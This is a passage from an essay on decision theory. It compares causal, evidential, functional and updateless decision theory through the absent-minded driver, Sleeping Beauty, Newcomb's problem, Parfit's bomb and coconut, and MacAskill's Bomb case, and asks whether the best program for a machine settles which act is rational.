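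In another variation, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't made the prediction yet. Once it has signed, it does $1,000 better by leaving the $1,000, whatever is in the opaque box, so the predictor will expect it to do that. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, signing is worth $690,000 after the cost of the contract, and not signing is worth $11,000. The engineer could have got the same behavior without the $300,000 contract by writing different code.

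### Forgetting

The two views also differ if the machine forgets things. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two towns has a buyer for the machine's cargo. The machine learns the result and can sell at once, for $2 after heads or $1 after tails. It can also travel on, but it will have forgotten the result by the time it has to pick a town. The right town pays $3 and the wrong one pays nothing. The best plan is to sell at once after heads, but to travel on after tails and pick the tails town. This plan earns $2.50 on average. But a machine that has just seen heads would rather travel on and pick the *heads* town, for $3.

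It can do this only if it can change its later choice without remembering the toss. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein compare a problem with this structure to a battlefield where an officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to tell the artillery whether to fire.

The conflict is stranger when the same code runs twice and can't distinguish the two runs. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver is absent-minded, so at an exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. A program that runs once at each exit, with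 the same input and no stored memory, is in the same position.

If he has to do the same thing at every junction, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction, he should think it equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting then seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to exit after all. Yet he always knew he would reach a junction, and his preferences haven't changed.

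He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3. He could follow this plan by rolling a die at each junction and exiting on a 1 or 2.

Now suppose he is at a junction with this plan in mind. He reaches the second junction only two thirds as often as the first, so he is 3/5 confident that he is at the first. He wonders whether to switch to some other *p*, which he would use here and at any junction still to come:

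3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, and keeping to 2/3 only 1.6. But in the bar, a plan to continue with probability 1/3 was worth 1. The only plan this reasoning would never lead him to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which was worth about 1.19 in the bar, less than the 4/3 from continuing with probability 2/3.

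### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. A driver at a junction controls only what he does there, so he should take his behavior at the other junction as given. He should also recognize that he will reason the same way at both junctions.

Suppose he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second:

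3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If he continues now, he gets 1 for certain at the second junction. At the first, he goes on to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, or 2 on average:

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar. If his plan had used any other probability, one act would look better than the other.

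Wei Dai notes in a LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that this reply is more complicated than the calculation in the bar and fails if the driver can't randomize. If his plan is always to continue, exiting looks better. If his plan is always to exit, he must be at the first junction, where continuing would let him exit at the second and get home. So under either plan the opposite act looks better, although in the bar continuing was clearly the better plan. Dai wonders why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out, much as UDT recommends.

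Piccione and Rubinstein aren't convinced either. They ask why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence of what he will do at the other junction, where he will face the same situation. This is close to the dispute between CDT and EDT. Aumann and colleagues hold the other run's choice fixed, as CDT does, while the driver who considers one *p* for both junctions reasons more as EDT does.

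Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a version of the problem in which the driver runs a program at each junction to calculate the rational probability of continuing. Before acting on the answer, he must type Y to accept it, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with a different fixed probability. Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.8, as before. So maximizing expected utility seems to require him to erase a program that gives the best plan.

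This time he can't reply that he controls only the present junction, because installing a new program changes what happens at the next one. But the option of typing N also changes what he should have planned in the bar. If he types N one time in four, he can expect 1.375, compared with 4/3 if he always types Y. The new program lets his behavior at the second junction depend on what he did at the first, which his memory couldn't do. A sensible planner would therefore use the offer too, so it is not a fair test of whether 2/3 was the best plan without it.

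### Which beliefs go with which theory

The driver's credence of 3/5 that he is at the first junction is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where or when one is, or which copy one is. People disagree about how to form such beliefs, and the standard example is *Sleeping Beauty*. Someone is put to sleep, then woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She forgets each waking, so she can't tell whether she has been awake before. "Thirders" think that when she wakes up, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because on average only a third of wakings follow heads. "Halvers" think it should still be 1/2, because she already knew she would wake up at least once.

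Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins *x* dollars if this is the only waking and loses $1 if there are two. Someone who always accepts will win *x* or lose $2 with equal probability, so the best plan is to accept if *x* is above 2. Whether she follows that plan depends on her beliefs together with her decision theory:

- A thirder who follows CDT treats each bet separately. She accepts if *x*/3 is more than 2/3, so she needs *x* to be above 2, which fits the best plan.
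- A halver who follows EDT reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at both wakings. She also needs *x* to be above 2.
- A halver who follows CDT accepts if *x* is above 1, and loses money on average when *x* is 1.10. Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet like this as an objection to halving.
- A thirder who follows EDT gives double waking a probability of 2/3 and then counts the loss twice as well. She needs *x* to be above 4, so she turns down some profitable bets.

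The same pairings work for the driver. The general form of thirding gives each junction a probability in proportion to how often his plan takes him there, which is how he arrived at 3/5. Combining this with CDT gives the calculation by Aumann and colleagues. The general form of halving that works, *double halving*, gives each complete course of events the probability it had at the outset, as long as it includes at least one moment like the present. Every trip passes at least one junction, so the driver's probabilities of getting home and of ending up at the motel are the same as they were in the bar. If he also follows EDT and considers a single *p* for both junctions, he again maximizes 4*p* − 3*p*² and keeps his plan.

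The other two pairings go wrong here too. A double halver who follows CDT is 2/3 confident that he is at the first junction. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he drops his plan. A thirder who follows EDT must let his credence vary with *p*, because *p* affects how often he reaches the second junction. He maximizes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*) and continues with probability 0.53. One of Dai's commenters explains that this formula counts a trip past both junctions twice, even though the driver receives its payoff only once. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends pairing EDT with thirding against this objection and others.

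Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out the general results, which they credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), building on Piccione and Rubinstein. An agent who follows EDT with double halving will never see a reason to change a plan that was best at the outset. Whenever such an agent sees no reason to change a plan, an agent who follows CDT with thirding sees none either. The two pairings are equivalent if the agent never faces the same situation twice in one run.

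Surprisingly, CDT gets this right even though it ignores that the driver will act the same way at both junctions, because thirding gives the other junction the right weight. If the driver slightly raises his probability of continuing from 2/3 at both junctions, he gains 2 per unit of added probability at the first, where continuing is worth 2 and exiting 0. At the second he loses 3 per unit, since continuing gets him 1 instead of 4, but he arrives there only two thirds as often. The gain and the loss therefore cancel, which is why 2/3 is the best plan. A driver at a junction who considers only his present act compares the same gain of 2 and loss of 3, with credences of 3/5 and 2/5. These credences are in the same proportion as the frequencies with which he reaches the two junctions, so the gain and the loss cancel for him too.

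This works only for small changes, so an agent can stick with a plan that is far from the best. In an example by Tewolde and colleagues, a program chooses between L, C and R. If it chooses L, it forgets this and faces the same choice once more. If it chooses R, it then chooses between X and Y, without knowing whether it chose L first. It earns 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R first and then Y. Any other sequence earns nothing.

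| Plan | Expected value | Would CDT with thirding change it? | Would EDT with double halving change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose C, and X if asked | 0 | No | Yes |
| Choose R, then Y | 1 | No | No |
| Choose L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | No | No |

A program that plans to choose C earns nothing, but a single departure from the plan wouldn't help, because earning 5 takes both an L and an R. An EDT agent can see that mixing L and R at both choices would be better. But it stays with the plan of choosing R and then Y, because leaving that plan would mean changing its behavior in two different situations at once. The engineer can in principle avoid this difficulty by changing the whole program, but finding the best plan can be very hard in practice. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would also solve many other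 problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

These cases can also arise in software. Tewolde and colleagues describe a system that recommends content on many people's phones, where each copy acts for a day without contact with the others. If every copy showed the same content, the designers would learn little, so they do better if each copy randomizes. The results also depend on the kind of forgetting involved. The usual assumption is that situations fall into separate groups, and that the agent can't tell apart the situations within a group. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes this assumption and finds a case in which the best plan fails even the test that Aumann and colleagues use.

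### When the program might be the forecast

An agent facing a predictor can be in a position like the forgetful driver's. If the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent's code, that code runs once for the forecast and once for the real choice, and the agent may be unable to tell which run it is in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how close CDT can get to the best plan by taking this uncertainty into account.

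Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it equally likely that it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If it is the real agent, leaving the $1,000 costs it $1,000. For a CDT agent, leaving the $1,000 is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The machine in the city can reason the same way. If the driver tested its code by simulating its arrival, the machine might be in that test, and paying there would cause him to give it a ride. Since the ride is worth $999,000 to the engineer if the machine goes on to pay, under CDT the machine should pay if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is in the test. This works only because the machine would care about the engineer's money even if the machine were a simulation. A simulated traveler who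 cared only about his own survival would have no such reason to pay.

A less accurate predictor fits the same model. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After tails he simulates the agent, and after heads he decides at random whether to fill the box, so he is right 75% of the time. A thirder will be 1/3 confident that she is the simulation, and a halver 1/4. With either credence, leaving the $1,000 is the better choice under CDT. It is also the best plan, worth $750,000 on average compared with $251,000 for taking both boxes.

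The model even covers some people who aren't running anyone's code. Cooper and colleagues imagine two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, without remembering her first choice. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would cooperate with the same probability if, at each choice, she simulated Dorothea three times, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and give herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

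It is a stretch to say that Dorothea should *believe* this, since she knows her twin isn't simulating her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with anything that reliably does what she does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. But a CDT agent who knew a predictor had only studied her past behavior could deny that she might be the prediction, and would then take both boxes.

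The method also has mathematical limits. When the other party's behavior changes smoothly with the agent's own probabilities, there are always self-locating beliefs that make the best plan acceptable to CDT. When the behavior changes continuously but not smoothly, the method can approximate the problem with simulations and get as close as needed to a best plan. When the behavior jumps, in some problems no reasonable self-locating beliefs reconcile CDT with the best plan.

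## Whether the best program settles what is rational to do

Sometimes an agent's best act differs from its best plan, whatever the agent believes about its own location. Anyone who wants to say what is rational must then choose between the act and the plan. In the simple example of the machine in the city, all sides agree that the engineer should install code that pays the driver, but they disagree about whether this makes it rational for the machine to pay him.

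One view is that an act is rational if it is the output of the program it was rational to install. We can call this the *transfer principle*, since it transfers a verdict on the whole program to each of its acts. If it is true, we can use the engineer's calculations to determine what is rational to do, and paying is rational even for a machine that has already had its ride.

### Keeping agreements

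The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view like this about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximizer* always does what will be best for her, so she breaks an agreement whenever that is better for her. A *constrained maximizer* keeps her agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when breaking one would be better for her. She gains because other people make agreements with her that they wouldn't make with a straightforward maximizer, rather than from keeping her word on any one occasion.

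It might seem better still to look trustworthy and then cheat. As Parfit (2001) recounts in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, because they can't always hide their intentions while they negotiate. How translucent they need to be depends on the numbers. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs faced, and suppose that half the people one meets are constrained. Two constrained people recognize each other 80% of the time and cooperate. A straightforward person fools a constrained one 10% of the time. In all other meetings both sides defect. The average scores are then:

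Constrained: 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.75

Straightforward: 0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2

Cheating becomes the better policy only if it works more than 32% of the time.

The argument so far shows, at most, that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer. Gauthier went further, as MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*. He claimed that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits, and that once someone has it, it is rational for her to act on it. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Stephen Darwall discusses a more general version of this step, from the claim that it is rational to accept a theory of rationality to the claim that the theory is correct. The averages above don't support the step, because they compare kinds of people. They don't show what is rational for someone whose partner has already cooperated and who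 can now get 5 points or 3.

### Why aren't you rich?

Yudkowsky and Soares try to support the step from the best program to the rational choice by asking which agents do best. They think followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, because its followers get more of what they want out of life. They say it would be strange if some other theory were correct and parents had to hide the textbooks from their children.

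Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would bind herself beforehand to leave the $1,000 if she could. They conclude that she should leave it even if she never had the chance to bind herself. Predictably leaving the $1,000 is what earns the million, and binding oneself takes foresight and often money. A CDT agent also wouldn't bind herself in every case. She would turn down an offer to bind her not to smoke in the smoking lesion case, since giving up smoking wouldn't make her any healthier.

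People who take both boxes have long faced the taunt "if you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied that they never had the chance, because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. By the time they chose, the opaque box was empty, and declining the $1,000 would have left them with nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward irrationality. Someone could give a fortune to everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably leaves the $1,000, however they reach that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does better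 than FDT.

They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could copy an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how an agent acts, but the FDT agent always loses, while other agents may not. Schwarz adds that a defender of CDT wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control.

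The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that each theory does best by the kind of utility it says matters, so a contest over utility can't show which theory is right. A less convincing example is the claim that EDT's followers come out ahead in the smoking lesion case because they smoke less and so have better health on average. If a person's decision theory has nothing to do with whether she has the lesion, EDT's followers will have the lesion and get cancer as often as anyone else, and they will also miss the pleasure of smoking.

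The taunt also depends on which agents we compare, as it does with the transparent boxes. Among machines that have reached the city, those that keep the money are the richest.

### An agent that is its own principal

A program that can rewrite its own code is its own principal. Suppose two drivers use the desert road. One copied the machine's code on Monday, and the other will copy it on Wednesday. The machine follows causal decision theory, and on Tuesday it can rewrite itself.

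The new code will affect what Wednesday's driver reads, so the machine has the same reason the engineer had to write "pay" for him. It can't affect Monday's copy, so the machine writes "keep the money" for Monday's driver. If Monday's driver is good enough at forecasting, he will predict Tuesday's rewrite and leave the machine in the desert. The rewritten machine, which LessWrong writers call "Son-of-CDT", doesn't follow CDT. It doesn't follow FDT either, because FDT would pay both drivers.

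CDT implies that agents should stop using it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts heavily against the theory. They want to call a decision procedure "rational" only if the best theory of rational action endorses it. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess, accept that it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. Their position seems tenable. Under CDT, the rational act is the one with the best expected effects, and replacing one's own code is an act with effects like any other. If the machine rewrites itself on Tuesday, it is following CDT, so the rewrite doesn't show that CDT was false.

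FDT, too, endorses itself only under certain conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, it endorses itself in fair problems. Schwarz imagines someone who gives bad options to FDT agents and good ones to CDT agents. An engineer who knew about this person would be unwise to build an FDT agent, and an FDT agent who found out in time would have reason to rewrite herself.

### The bomb and the coconut

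If a theory can consistently recommend becoming someone who ignores it, then a rational change of character might lead to irrational acts. Parfit argued that this does happen. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines sharing an island with someone who always carries out threats and who has a bomb that could kill them both. The other islander threatens to use the bomb unless Parfit works for him. Parfit responds by visibly turning himself into someone who ignores all threats. There would then be no point in threatening him, and his slavery would almost certainly end.

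One day the other islander forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, as he has made himself disposed to do, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut. *Bombs and coconuts* uses this sort of reasoning against Gauthier, whose argument would also show that it is rational to die for a coconut. Gauthier's view looks plausible when applied to trustworthiness because keeping a promise seems sensible anyway.

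Becoming a threat-ignorer may involve coming to believe that ignoring threats is rational. That belief would be useful, but as Parfit pointed out, a useful belief can be false. For example, patients may feel better because they believe a medicine works, even if it doesn't.

Gauthier later changed his view and treated the promise and the coconut differently. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent still expects to do better by doing so than if she had never adopted it. A machine that pays in the city ends up with $999,000, far more than a machine programmed to refuse could have expected, so it should pay. Parfit should hand over the coconut, because refusing would leave him dead, which is worse than the slavery he would have faced without his plan to refuse.

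This fits many people's intuitions, but it gives up the claim that the best program settles what is rational to do. If Parfit would hand over the coconut once the threat was made, the other islander could see this and would keep making threats, so from the outside view it would have been better to be someone who refuses. Gauthier's test also needs a defense against CDT, since it is unclear why a machine that is already safe in the city should care how it would have done with a different plan.

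### What is left of the engineer's reason

Code that pays made a ride far more likely, so the engineer had reason to install it. The dispute is about how much of that reason, if any, remains after the ride.

Defenders of CDT say that nothing is left, because the machine can no longer do anything to bring about a rescue. Defenders of FDT reply that the forecast still depends on what the machine's function returns. Defenders of UDT reply that the machine should keep weighing the outcomes as the engineer did. None of these replies follows from the engineer's calculations, which would be the same whichever reply was right.

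The transfer principle is also too broad, even for someone who thinks the machine should pay. The single rule "pay" saved $5 of battery power per trip compared with a program that works out what to do. Suppose one driver in 1,000 gives everybody a ride without forecasting anything. The rule pays him $1,000 for no reason, but this costs the engineer an average of only $1 per trip, so it is still the best program to install. Yet paying this driver isn't rational according to any of the four theories. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the related point that the best decision procedure for a human brain is a collection of rough rules that would look nothing like CDT, EDT or FDT.

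Even if a defender restricts the principle to programs with unlimited time and power, FDT's recommendation can still differ from the engineer's choice. In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have a child. An engineer designing the son to have a good life would program him not to have a child, because nothing she put into his program could affect whether his father had him.

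In Schwarz's main example against FDT, a blackmailer has learned a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet if you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

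FDT's advice here depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case in which the secret would do $1,000,000 of damage and the blackmailer wants $1,000. An agent who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $900, so FDT recommends it. FDT would recommend paying if the error rate were 0.11%, because refusing would then cost an average of $1,100. In Schwarz's case, with the same damage and a price of $1, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than one time in a million.

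One of Schwarz's readers objected that FDT does worse than CDT only in situations that its followers hardly ever get into. Schwarz granted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does in a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish agents generally do better with CDT. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

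### A note from a dead predictor

William MacAskill's case *Bomb* makes the consequences of refusing as severe as he could make them. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box and so put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

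Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take the bomb. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates a principle any decision theory should respect, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility.

The machine in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if it pays, since it knows that it could have $1,000,000 instead of $999,000. Anyone who thinks it should pay has therefore rejected the principle, and *Bomb* shows how bad the consequences of doing so can be. People who would pay the driver but leave the bomb alone need to explain the difference. Gauthier's later test offers one explanation, which is that the machine that pays is still better off for having had its plan, while the agent who burns to death isn't.

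From the outside view, taking the left box is clearly the better policy. An agent with that policy burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise saves $100, which is a good deal unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶. Abram Demski, who worked on the five-and-ten problem, defends the policy in comments on MacAskill's post. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor, lost, and then called the bet foolish.

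The comparison shows that the policy was good, but it leaves out the choice that makes the case hard. The agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live, whereas the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have landed. If she could take back her stake after seeing the dice, most people would advise her to. Demski would presumably answer that nobody offers such good odds to gamblers who take back their stakes.

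MacAskill had another objection to judging acts by prior probabilities. Suppose someone used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If she goes by her earlier beliefs, it seems she should order avocado. Demski replied that UDT judges policies, and that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to order whichever she turns out to like. UDT ignores what an agent has learned only when her choice in one situation affects how things go in another, as when there is a predictor.

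Demski also argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way for agents to end up in it, which he calls the problem's "construction". We should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. In *Bomb*, nearly all the agents who would take the left box find it empty.

Schwarz denies almost exactly this when he says that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. Demski's condition is reasonable as a demand for clear examples, and MacAskill's description did leave open whether the simulation saw a bomb. But a full account of how the agent came to be there won't settle the matter by itself. A defender of CDT can accept every detail of the construction and still say that the agent should take the right-hand box, because she now knows which part of the construction she is in.

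Another reply is that the agent might be the simulation, in which case taking the left box would keep the bomb out of the real left box. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent, being conscious, would then know that she is real. This rebuts the claim that she might be simulated, but FDT doesn't depend on that claim. Under FDT, she should take the left box even if she is certain that she is real.

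The case also requires the agent to trust the predictor more than any real person could. One commenter remarks that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been wrong about the predictor than to be seeing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. Suppose the agent values her life at $10 million and thought beforehand that there was more than a one in 100,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who always plants a bomb. A policy of taking the left box then costs more than $100 on average, and even UDT recommends paying. This doesn't answer the objection to FDT in *Bomb*, where the agent knows how accurate the predictor is, but it does mean that people who follow FDT wouldn't burn themselves to death in any situation likely to arise.

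### Keeping the advice and dropping the word

Some writers have tried to keep FDT's advice without claiming that it is rational to burn. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (July 2026) starts with a case in which a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep a secret. Everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed beforehand to refusing. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and calls this "the great commitment".

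Someone who has made the commitment will pay the driver in the city while thinking that paying is irrational. As Schmied puts it, decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational. This is close to Parfit's view, except that Schmied wants people to stand by the commitment whatever happens. In the post's retelling of *Bomb*, a person sees the bomb, weeps, and reaches for the other box, but he can't bring himself to betray his past self and finally takes the left box, which holds the bomb.

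Schmied thinks the LessWrong writers are closer to the truth than commitment theory is, and offers the theory mainly as something their critics could accept. Wei Dai doesn't want to make that concession. Dai thinks that what "rational" means matters more than making the advice palatable, and that it is too early to give up on an account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational.

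Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more technical objection in a comment on Schmied's site. A CDT agent that makes the great commitment becomes a Son-of-CDT agent, not an FDT agent. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody was predicting them accurately enough before they made the commitment. That is plausible for people, but someone may have kept a copy of a machine's code for years, like the one Monday's driver made.

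It is also unclear how binding the commitment is. One reader would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self but wouldn't burn to death for one. Another worried about committing to something crazy. Schmied replied that the commitment is deliberately vague, and that anyone who found it had crazy implications could decide they had never meant those. But a driver who reads the machine's code would see that exception too, and he has no reason to stop for the machine if it can decide in the city that it never meant to include cases like this one.

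The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the same post, thinks CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT is about which act is rational and FDT is about which decision algorithm is rational. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that, contrary to what people assume, the rational algorithm doesn't have to produce the rational act. He therefore rejects the transfer principle, even though he sees merit in FDT. Yudkowsky objected that FDT compares the outputs of one algorithm, not different algorithms, so it is about which act to choose.

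Stuart Armstrong, who proposed pragmatic FDT, compares *Bomb* to a ransomware attack. Criminals who encrypt a company's data take a risk and get nothing if the company refuses to pay, so they attack only companies they expect to pay. A company known to refuse is almost always safe, but occasionally the criminals misjudge one and it loses its data. Armstrong regards that loss as a consequence of following a good policy. FDT's critics judge refusal by its outcome for a company that has already been attacked, while its defenders judge it as a policy, and Armstrong doesn't think the word "rational" settles which of them is correct.

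Bentham's Bulldog insists that decision theories are about rationality, not how to program an AI, and that someone who only cares about programming shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers. He is probably right about the word "rational", and FDT's defenders could give it up and lose very little. But the agent with the bomb in front of her still has to take one box or the other, and it doesn't help her to learn that she should take the left in one sense and the right in another.

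### When the program wants something else

Until now, the machine has wanted exactly what the engineer wants. Schwarz points out that she could get an agent that keeps its promises and resists blackmail without touching its decision theory, by changing what it cares about. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A woman who cares only about her own sentence should confess, according to CDT. If she cares equally about her clone's, she will add the two sentences together:

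| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| She confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes much better, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, a man proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in makes a poor target for blackmail. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

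In the desert, the engineer could use a CDT machine that would rather lose $1,000 than leave a debt unpaid, like the one that was hard to tell apart from a UDT machine. The driver would see in its code that it pays, so the engineer would do as well as with any other code that pays. The success of machines that pay therefore isn't evidence for FDT in particular. Schwarz's method has drawbacks. The machine would also pay a driver who gives everyone a ride, and it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz thinks situations like Newcomb's practically never arise.

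The engineer would now prefer that this machine keep the $1,000 in the city, but the machine would rather pay. CDT's defenders can say that paying is rational for the machine without relying on the transfer principle, because paying serves the machine's own goals.

When the designer's and the machine's goals differ in other ways, the principle gives the wrong answer. Suppose the engineer gives her machine one strong desire, to preserve itself, which keeps it away from cliffs. She also adds an overriding rule to drive into a flooded river if that would save her cargo. This may well be the best program for her to install, but driving into the river isn't rational for the machine, because it defeats the machine's only desire. FDT's defenders would agree, since FDT ranks outcomes by the agent's own values. Similarly, natural selection favored traits that left more descendants, but that gives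 nobody a reason to have as many children as possible.

The transfer principle is therefore plausible only if the principal chooses the program by the program's own goals. Gauthier's bargainers and a machine that rewrites itself seem to meet this condition, because they choose for themselves. Even then, the principle may fail if an agent cares about herself in particular. One of MacAskill's commenters considers a selfish agent in *Bomb* who can't tell whether she is the real person or a simulation that has also been shown a bomb. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box will kill her. She therefore takes the right box. UDT can't recommend this, because it ranks whole histories of the world and can't represent a preference about which person in them is her.

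Another commenter objected that, before she opened her eyes, even this agent would have wanted to bind herself to take the left box. The first commenter replied that she hadn't bound herself, and that, given what she cares about, it was hard to say what would be wrong with her taking the right box.

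## What a decision theory should evaluate

The dispute over the machine in the city would largely disappear if CDT and FDT answered different questions. Which act is best, which policy is best and which program is best are separate questions, and their answers may differ. The engineer could then be right that "pay" is the best code, and a defender of CDT could be right that keeping the money is the best act. Several writers have proposed settling the dispute this way, but Abram Demski argued in 2026 that it doesn't work.

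### Standards and procedures

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which is the standard that something has to meet, and a *decision procedure*, which is the method a person uses to decide. In chess the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose. She does better with rules such as "don't bring your queen out too early". Similarly, someone can believe that the right act is whichever does the most good and still advise people to keep their promises without working out the consequences, because people will do more good that way.

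MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for evaluating acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which agents get the most utility over their lives, which MacAskill takes to be a question about procedures. On this reading, FDT evaluates an act only indirectly, by whether it conforms to the best procedure. Rule consequentialism in ethics has the same structure, applying the transfer principle to rules instead of programs. Rule consequentialists rank sets of rules by their consequences and call an act right if it follows the best set, even when breaking a rule would do more good.

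MacAskill prefers *global expected utility theory*, which applies one standard to everything. The right act, character, rule or program is the one with the highest expected utility. Combined with CDT, this implies that defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell what she is like. In the desert, keeping the money is the right act even though the right code is code that pays. MacAskill denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since the act of paying is irrational and the disposition behind it is rational.

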